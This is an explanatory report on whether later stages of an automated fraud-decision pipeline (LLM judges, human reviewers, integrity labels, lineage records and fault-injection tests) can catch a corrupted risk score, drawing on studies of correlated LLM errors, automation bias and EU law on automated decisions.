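An obvious way to get an independent verdict is to hide the score from the judge. *Who Makes the Decision?* tested a blind-first version of the pipeline, which removed every score from the judge's prompt and ran the wallet rule separately. This version sent a case to a person if the judge and the rule disagreed, or if the gate did not support the judge's flag.

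The score still leaked through the evidence, because the investigator had seen it while gathering that evidence. The researchers tried to predict whether a transaction had a high or low score using only the form of the investigator's record, such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigator had run out of steps. Given one transaction of each kind, this method would correctly pick the one with the higher score about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

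The score also affected which regulations the pipeline retrieved. In the written cases, the pipeline's search queries, which depended on the score, found 14% of the relevant clauses, while queries built from the facts found 52%. A blind judge would therefore have received the wrong clauses as well as evidence shaped by the score. The judge would be independent only if the score were also hidden from every agent that gathers evidence for it.

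The blind-first version also increased the review load. The table gives the share of runs in which a person would have seen the case.

| Judge and design | 80 legitimate transactions | 8 illicit transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, score visible | 50% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, score visible | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, blind-first | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, blind-first | 73% | 100% |

Without the score, Llama flagged every case, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it could tell illicit transactions from legitimate ones. Qwen did slightly better than a random selection. It would have sent reviewers about 58 legitimate transactions and all 8 illicit ones, so 12% of their cases would be illicit, compared with 9% of the 88 transactions in the table. Illicit transactions would be much rarer in ordinary traffic.

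With only 8 illicit transactions, one case changes a rate by more than 12 points, so the rise from 45% to 100% is promising but very uncertain. The researchers wrote the money-laundering cases themselves, without outside review by compliance officers, and studied only one pipeline in depth. The findings about structure depend less on sample size, because even with more cases, a quotation check would not test relevance, and evidence would not be independent of a score that the investigator used to gather it.

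### Shared errors between language models

Instead of hiding the score, a designer might use a model from another company as the later stage, hoping it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other collection, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

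Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even across companies. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one from another company may therefore add less independence than the designer hopes, although the strong judge will make fewer errors in total.

Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models make the same mistake. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models could often pick the same one even if they shared nothing but the question. In a pipeline, the reason they agree matters less than the effect, because a later stage that makes the same mistake as an earlier one won't catch it.

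Agreement measured on shared errors has another limitation when a stage only approves or declines. With two possible answers, any two wrong verdicts must agree, and the rate is always 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that avoids this problem:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{\text{cases where both models give the same wrong answer}}{\text{cases where at least one model is wrong}}$$

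Suppose the fraud model and the judge each get 10 of 100 orders wrong. If both are wrong on 6 orders, at least one is wrong on 14, and the measure is 6/14, or 43%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one order, and the measure would be about 1/19, or 5%.

An LLM judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is assessing marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A designer who uses an LLM judge to estimate a fraud model's error rate could easily underestimate it.

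In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that an LLM ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, around 20% received none. Part of this gap is desirable, since some applicants are poor matches for the job and every firm should reject them. The simulation shows that a second opinion from another model may do little to help a rejected applicant, but it does not measure how many of the rejections are mistakes.

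Newer models have the same problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. Ding estimated that about 38% would match by chance, after allowing for each model's preference for certain option letters. The match rate was also well above chance for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 6 of the 12 questions both got wrong, which could be chance. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since all four models were marked wrong on six questions and all chose the same alternative on one of these.

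Asking one model repeatedly gives even weaker support. Ding analysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1 gave to the same question. The most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% when at least 80% of the 50 answers agreed, so accepting a verdict because the judge repeated it would have improved accuracy by almost nothing. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, which was right in 72% of its high-agreement cases.

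Taking a vote among many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors. Weaker models can also lower a vote's accuracy, but independence would have largely made up for this. If 15 independent models were each right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

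At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure overstates how many questions the models could answer without guessing, because at least one of 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often be right by chance. It also has no direct use in a pipeline, which has no way to identify the model with the right answer.

### People who defer to automated advice

A human reviewer does not share a language model's training, but can still copy its answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Liu and Gao describe two kinds of error that result: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system did not flag. In the headphones example, a reviewer might refund a legitimate payment because of the score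 of 82, or overlook a stolen card because of a score of 12.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which students doing a simulated flight task made both kinds of error when they had an imperfect automated aid. It also cites a study of dermatologists whose accuracy fell when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Expertise therefore doesn't remove the effect, though it may reduce it.

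People accept automated judgements partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A payment reviewer with hundreds of cases in the queue also saves work by accepting the displayed risk level, since agreeing takes one click and disagreeing means investigating.

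*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks like those in their own work, and studies that did find it under similar conditions found weaker evidence. A count of studies ignores their size and quality, but the pattern is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to trained fraud analysts. Few experiments reproduce a long shift with a full queue, so it would also be unwise to assume that the analysts are immune.

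According to the research that Liu and Gao review, showing the reviewer an explanation can increase over-reliance on the AI, but reduces it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer told that the delivery address is new can check that one field, whereas a fluent paragraph about "elevated behavioural risk" contains nothing specific to check and may make the score more persuasive.

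People rely less on the AI if they have to commit to a decision before they see its recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that found this benefit, but people in the experiment trusted and preferred designs without the requirement. A company that chose the review screen its reviewers liked best could therefore end up with the one that made them least independent.

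*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that reviewers should document their reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing, and that organisations should audit a sample of the agreements. The calculation at the start of this section supports this focus on agreements. A reviewer who agrees with the score may have worked carefully or just copied it, whereas one who overrules it has shown some independence.

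### When a score legally counts as the decision

European law has had to settle a similar question: if a lender refuses a loan because of a credit score from another company, which of them made the decision? Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person is lawful only in certain circumstances, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

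Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about how the scoring worked and for his data to be erased. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. One could argue that SCHUFA had only prepared a decision that the lender then made.

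In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court rejected that argument. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's probability of repaying and a third party "draws strongly" on that value to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. An earlier stage can therefore make the legally relevant decision even though a later stage issues it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two grounds for the ruling. The first was that, according to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The second was a gap in the protection of people subject to an automated decision, who have a right to meaningful information about its logic. If only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, an applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score that the agency had calculated.

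The Article 22 obligations therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court returned the case to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption permitted the practice.

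"Draws strongly" is close to what decision-source attribution measures, though the Court did not require this measurement. The refusal rate the Court relied on is weaker evidence of dependence than it may appear. Even a lender that assessed every application independently would refuse most people with very low scores, because many of them also have low incomes or large debts. An auditor could distinguish dependence from agreement by changing only the score and checking whether the lender's decision changed. A lender could also use this test to defend itself by showing that its staff or its judge did not simply follow the agency.

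Whether the judgment applies beyond lending depends on how serious the consequences are. Declining an order for headphones might not affect a customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Closing a customer's bank account because of a fraud score is much more likely to do so.

The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package, but they have not become law. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a revised draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

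The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) lists no change to automated decisions, but it is a summary and may leave out smaller amendments. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only after the Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it therefore still applied at the end of October 2026, but the negotiations could reopen the Commission's proposal.

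## Conditions for trusting a later stage

A shop that trusts the judge in the headphones example expects it to stop most contaminated scores from causing wrong decisions. This expectation depends on five claims about the judge, and the shop can check each of them.

| Claim about the later stage | A check that could show it is false | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has evidence that did not pass through the score | Change the score at its source, rerun every stage and see which evidence stays the same | Yes, unless the fault shows in the scores themselves |
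| It forms its judgement before seeing the score | Compare the times of the verdict and the score's arrival | No, but it helps |
| It can change the outcome | Reverse its verdict and recompute the final decision | Yes |
| It has an adequate fallback | Decide past orders with the score removed | Yes |
| Someone has tested it with known bad scores | Read the test records | Not for the stage to work, but for anyone to have grounds to trust it |

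Without evidence from outside the score, the judge can't recognise that a score of 82 is false, though a batch monitor sometimes can. Evidence that an agent chose because of the score is only partly independent of it, as the leak in the blind-first cryptocurrency pipeline showed. If the agent stops looking up the purchase history when the score is changed to 12, the inclusion of that history in the evidence depends on the score.

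Some judges reject a bad score after seeing it, so judging before seeing the score is not strictly necessary. But if the judge sees the score first, the shop has to rely on its ability to discount that score, which warnings have not reliably improved. Judging first cannot replace evidence, though, because a judge that can't read the relevant features is only guessing when it commits to an early verdict.

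A correct verdict doesn't help the order if a gate cancels it or an override decides the case anyway. A monitor that can't change decisions may still be worth running, because its reports can lead to repairs, but the shop shouldn't count it as protection for the current order.

Rejecting a score helps only if the fallback is good enough. If Wang and Vemuri's agent had rejected its graph network's output more often without having better evidence, its accuracy would probably have fallen.

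Performance on ordinary orders isn't enough to establish whether an untested judge works well. The judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment looked almost perfect until the researchers removed entries from the record the judges relied on.

A weakness in one condition limits the benefit of the others. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of contaminated scores, half of its verdicts take effect, and the fallback is then right 85% of the time. Only 34% of the contaminated cases get a correct decision through the fallback. Even a judge that meets all five conditions can fail, for example because it shares a blind spot with the fraud model.

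### Withholding the score

A blind-first design for the shop would hide the score from the judge and send an order to a human reviewer whenever the judge's verdict and the score disagreed. The reviewer should also see the order before the score, or the score may sway the reviewer instead of the judge.

This design creates a lot of work. Suppose 200 of 10,000 orders are fraudulent, the fraud model and the judge each flag 50% of fraudulent orders and 5% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 100 fraudulent orders and 931 legitimate ones. At five minutes per order, reviewing all 1,031 takes about 86 hours.

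The disagreement rate can also reveal a fault, but a fault does not always raise it. If a bug sets every order's score to 82, disagreements jump from about 10% of orders to 94%, so the shop needs a rule that suspends the score before the queue overwhelms its reviewers. If the bug sets every score to 12, disagreements fall to about 6% because the score no longer flags anything. The review queue gets shorter, while the number of frauds that neither stage flags doubles from 50 to 100.

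### Checks and flags at the hand-off

The best place to check a score is the first hand-off, before other stages turn it into verdicts, summaries and block lists. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the first gate caught most of the errors that any gate caught, and only 1 of 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

A fraud team lacks the reference figures that those gates used, but it can create a few by sending test orders with known correct scores through the live model every hour. At Equifax, a test file with a missed payment about to grow too old to count might have exposed the stuck date, because the score would not have risen on the expected day. Test orders can still miss a fault that affects only some customers or swaps scores between records.

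The hand-off should also include provenance: the model version, the time of the calculation, the inputs, and whether the score is valid, missing or deliberately altered. Where possible, code should act on this information. If the prompt only notes that a score is invalid, the judge may still give it weight, whereas code can remove the score and start the fallback.

A later model can flag whether an earlier model's output seems valid. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026) adds an LLM after a classifier that identifies faults in wells. The LLM cites specific sensor readings and marks whether the classifier's proposal seems valid. It rejected 73.7% of wrong proposals. How useful this flag is also depends on how many correct proposals the LLM rejects and what the engineers do after a rejection.

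### Letting a judge overrule only with evidence

A judge with power over the outcome can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. In one answer, the first step identifies Qatar as the host, the second gives Qatar's capital as Dubai, and the conclusion is Dubai. The conclusion follows from the step before it, so a judge that gives one overall score may rate the answer highly even though the retrieved documents contradict it.

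Their remedy, evidence-locked selection, leaves the judge unchanged but restricts what it can overrule. For questions answered from documents, it works as follows:

1. The system collects four candidate answers and makes the most common one the default.
2. The judge names the candidate it prefers, and a further request derives and checks a new answer, called a repair.
3. A program looks for each answer word for word in the retrieved documents. An answer that appears there has a certificate.
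4. If the default has a certificate, it stands. If only the default lacks one, or the judge's choice has one and the default does not, the judge's choice wins.
5. If neither has a certificate but the repair does, the repair wins. Otherwise the default stands.

Arithmetic problems have no documents to search, so the system returns the repair if it includes a usable number and a consistency check. Otherwise it returns the default. The table gives the share of correct answers, with DeepSeek-R1 7B as the judge. Zhang and colleagues finalized the rule before they used the 30 questions in the last column.

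| Method of choosing | 500 GSM8K problems | 300 HotpotQA questions | 30 further HotpotQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge alone | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Evidence-locked selection | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

The method beat the majority vote on both large sets by more than chance would easily explain. Its leads over the judge alone are less certain. On the 30 further questions, the locked method got 8 right and the judge alone got 3, but the sample is too small to establish that the method is better.

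The method kept the default on 22 of those 30 questions, replaced it with the judge's choice on 4, and replaced it with a repair on 4. Two of the eight replacements corrected a wrong answer, and none replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The other six apparently replaced one wrong answer with another, so a certificate was far from proof that an answer was correct.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the limits on the judge. But the locked method could also return repairs, which neither the majority vote nor the judge alone could choose. A fairer comparison would offer the repair to the judge as a fifth candidate.

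The certificate checks only whether an answer's words appear in the documents, so it rejects a correct paraphrase, such as "the Big Apple" when the documents say "New York City". It accepts words that appear in the documents without answering the question. For example, it would certify Dubai as the capital of the United Arab Emirates if a passage about airlines mentioned Dubai. It also accepts a wrong answer that the documents state, so it offers no protection against contaminated evidence.

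The choice of default matters even more in a payment pipeline than it does here, where the default was a vote among candidates. If a shop made the fraud score the default and let the judge overrule it only with a certificate, that requirement would protect a contaminated score as firmly as a valid one. A safer default might be to hold the order for review and require evidence from outside the score for either approval or refusal.

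### What accountable hand-offs achieved

Barrak's study of role-specialised pipelines tested another way to control a later stage, using structured hand-offs that save a record of every step. Barrak calls these hand-offs "accountable", and compared simple and accountable versions of eight pipelines on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in 5 and did not change in 2. The median gain was about 1.6 percentage points, the largest gain was 36.2 and the largest loss was 2.3.

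The largest gain came on programming questions, when a Claude Sonnet model filled all three roles. Later stages cannot have produced most of it, because when Claude went first in an accountable pipeline, its first answer was already right in 96% of attempts, compared with 54% when it answered the same questions alone. Across the three pipelines that Claude started, 15 of 381 first answers and 9 of the final answers were wrong. The prompt or the answer format therefore seems to have helped much more than the later checks.

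Barrak used the saved records to calculate how often each stage repaired a wrong answer and how often it harmed a right one. GPT-4o as critic had a repair rate of 5.2% and a harm rate of 0.9%, while Claude as critic had rates of 3.0% and 1.9%. An operator could use the difference between the two rates to decide whether a stage is worth keeping. Repair rates are hard to compare between pipelines, though, because a critic that follows a strong model has fewer errors to repair.

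Barrak's method attributes a wrong final answer to the last stage that changed a right answer to a wrong one, or to the planner if no later stage did. It never counts a critic's failure to notice an error as the cause, so the study's conclusion that most failures start with the planner depends partly on this definition. Evaluating a stage meant to catch contaminated scores also requires counting the errors it misses. The method also needs the correct answer to each question, which a shop doesn't have when it makes a decision.

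### Integrity labels

Computer security offers a way to keep track of doubtful inputs without knowing the correct answers. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force, assigns an integrity level to every program and every file. Under its "low-water mark" policy, a program that reads a less trusted file drops to that file's level:

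$$\ell_{\text{after}}(\text{program}) = \min\big(\ell_{\text{before}}(\text{program}),\ \ell(\text{file})\big)$$

A program can change only files at or below its own level. If information passes from file 1 through any number of programs to file n, it follows that

$$\ell(\text{file}_n) \le \ell(\text{file}_1)$$

Reading can only lower a program's trust level, and a program can't give what it writes a higher level than its own, so no chain of programs can make doubtful information look trustworthy. A stricter policy, now usually called the Biba model, stops a program from reading less trusted files at all.

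*SPA* (2026) applies the same rule to LLM agents, so a summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted, however reliable the model that wrote it. It also covers indirect influence. If an untrusted value decides which branch of a program runs, the actions in that branch inherit the value's low trust level. A fraud score that decides whether an agent searches for more evidence would pass on its label in this way, even if the agent never quotes the score.

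The rule becomes impractical when a model reads everything. Suppose the judge sees the fraud score, the delivery record and a note from the customer, who could have written anything. Every verdict based on such a note gets the note's low level. MITRE warned in 1977 that in one version of the policy every program and file could end up at the lowest level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a related failure, "label explosion", in which every output carries the labels of all the inputs and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

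One proposed solution replaces fixed labels with estimates of how much each input contributed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes another, in which a program finds the messages that influenced a response and has the model answer again with only those. If the judge reaches the same verdict without the customer's note, the verdict doesn't need the note's label.

Integrity levels also differ from probabilities. Two independent signals that agree can justify more confidence than either alone, but the minimum rule never raises a level. The rule is useful for judging what could have corrupted an output, but it is a poor guide to how likely the output is to be right.

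Labels cannot reveal an unknown fault. The 1977 report assumes someone has already established that each program works properly, and leaves internal errors to program verification. If the fraud model has a trusted label and a bug makes it return 82 for every order, those scores and the verdicts based on them are trusted too.

### Finding and reopening affected decisions

Once someone discovers the fault, the operator needs to know which decisions it affected. A label may show that a verdict used a trusted source, but not which score it used. Lineage records link each output to the specific inputs and versions behind it. *APPA* (2026) keeps both for LLM agents, using labels that describe the data and an append-only event log of what the agents did.

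Lineage forms a graph in which an arrow runs from each item to everything that used it. If B is the set of invalid scores, the decisions to examine are

$$D(B) = \{\,d : \text{a path leads from some } s \in B \text{ to } d\,\}$$

Suppose the shop learns that version 14 of its fraud model returned wrong scores from Monday morning to Wednesday evening. It first selects every score from that version and period, then traces them to the verdicts, refunds, block lists, stored summaries and training data they fed into. It recalculates the scores and reruns the later stages. A person reviews the orders whose decisions change and can reverse a refusal or remove a customer from a block list. The shop also has to correct stored copies and retrain any model that learned from the wrong decisions.

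Rerunning is an imperfect test because an LLM judge may return a different verdict by chance. For serious decisions, such as closing an account, the shop should reopen every affected case, even if the rerun gave the same result.

The records need to cover routing as well as direct use. If a wrong score of 12 kept an order from reaching the judge, there is no verdict to link to the score, and a log of the judge's inputs will not contain the order. The lineage must therefore record that the score caused the system to skip the judge. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods for LLM agents, makes the more general point that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as from its content.

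Even complete lineage helps only after someone discovers the fault. Equifax would have had fewer lenders and borrowers to trace if it had found its fault on the first day.

### A fault-injection test

Fault injection looks for weaknesses before a real fault does. For the headphones shop, the test would start with past orders whose outcomes the shop knows, including some from a random release of payments it would normally block. Each order would go through the whole pipeline under three conditions:

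- clean, with the correct score
- corrupted, with a wrong score and all the original facts unchanged
- no score, with the score marked as missing

The tester inserts the wrong score right after the fraud model, so that the judge, the fixed rules and the routing all receive it. Legitimate orders get a score of 82 instead of a low one, and fraudulent orders get a 12 instead of a high one. Each run gathers new evidence, because reusing the clean run's evidence would hide any leak through the investigator. If the judge requests the score again, it should get the same wrong value, as it would from a stuck model.

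The tester also has to confirm that each fault reached the stage being tested. In Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's experiment with mathematical tools, 27 of 248 planned faults never reached the agent, because it did not call the affected tool. They excluded those trials, which would otherwise have made the agents look more robust. In the shop's test, an order that skips the judge because of a low score should count towards the results for the whole pipeline but not for the judge.

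Three counts need to stay separate. The table shows invented results for 300 corrupted orders.

| What the tester counts | Orders |
|---|---|
| The judge reports that the score looks wrong | 120 |
| The judge's verdict differs from the clean run | 90 |
| The final decision differs from the clean run | 30 |

If the judge reported a problem in 40 of the 90 cases where its verdict changed, then in those 40 cases it followed the scores despite flagging them. The final decision changed in only 30 cases, so other stages kept most of the changed verdicts from affecting it. A fixed rule might have done this by chance, so the tester should find out which stage was responsible. The tester should also count false alarms, which are problems reported on clean orders.

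A judge may correct an error without mentioning it, as some of Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's agents did, so counting only the corrections it mentions understates how often it resists a bad score. Verdicts also vary by chance, and running the clean condition twice shows how many changes to expect without any fault. Missing verdicts should be counted separately, because a judge that returns nothing could otherwise appear to have resisted the fault.

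The no-score condition provides a baseline for judging how well the judge discounts corrupted scores. Suppose the pipeline decides 92% of clean orders correctly and 85% of orders without a score. If it decides 84% of corrupted orders correctly, the judge is discounting the bad scores almost completely. If it gets only 60% right, the pipeline would do better without a score whenever the fault occurs.

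A perfect result still leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. One failure would raise it to about 1.6%. Small tests give much weaker assurance: Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in all 28 corrupted trials with a required review, but the 95% interval that Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi report extends down to 87.7% accuracy. (Theirs is a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

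The trials must also be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 variations on each of 10 orders, and all variations of an order behave alike, the test effectively has only 10 trials and the bound is about 26%.

The bound applies only to orders like those in the test and to the kinds of fault the tester inserted. A pipeline that withstands swaps between 12 and 82 may still fail when scores are six months old, or when an attacker chooses a score of 64 to stay just below Stripe's elevated-risk band. To establish a 1% bound for each of five kinds of fault, the shop would need about 1,500 trials without a failure. It would also need to repeat the test after changing the judge, the prompt or the rules.

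### Weighing the costs

These safeguards take time. In evidence-locked selection, the judging and repair requests together added an average of 5 seconds per HotpotQA question to the time needed to produce the candidates. Barrak reports that accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and that the median response time rose from about 2 seconds in light configurations to between 20 and 25 seconds in heavier ones. Few customers would wait that long at a checkout. An online shop could take the payment immediately and finish the slower checks before it ships the order, but a bank has to finish them before it approves a cash withdrawal.

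Review time is also limited, so the shop could have people review disagreements only when the order is expensive or the decision is hard to reverse. For a cheap order, the review may cost more than the mistake it prevents.

Withholding an accurate score reduces accuracy even when nothing goes wrong. With the earlier figures of 95% accuracy for valid scores and 85% for the judge alone, a shop that let the judge decide every order would lose ten percentage points of accuracy on a normal day. Combining the score with the judge's recorded verdict afterwards could recover much of that loss, but an investigator without access to the score still can't search harder on riskier orders.

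The shop could instead hide the score from every later stage for a random 5% of orders. On the same figures, this would reduce accuracy less, lowering it by about half a percentage point overall. It would also help the shop distinguish a fault from a real change in its customers. Riskier orders during a holiday sale should raise refusals in both groups, while a bug in the fraud score should raise them only among orders for which the later stages receive the score.
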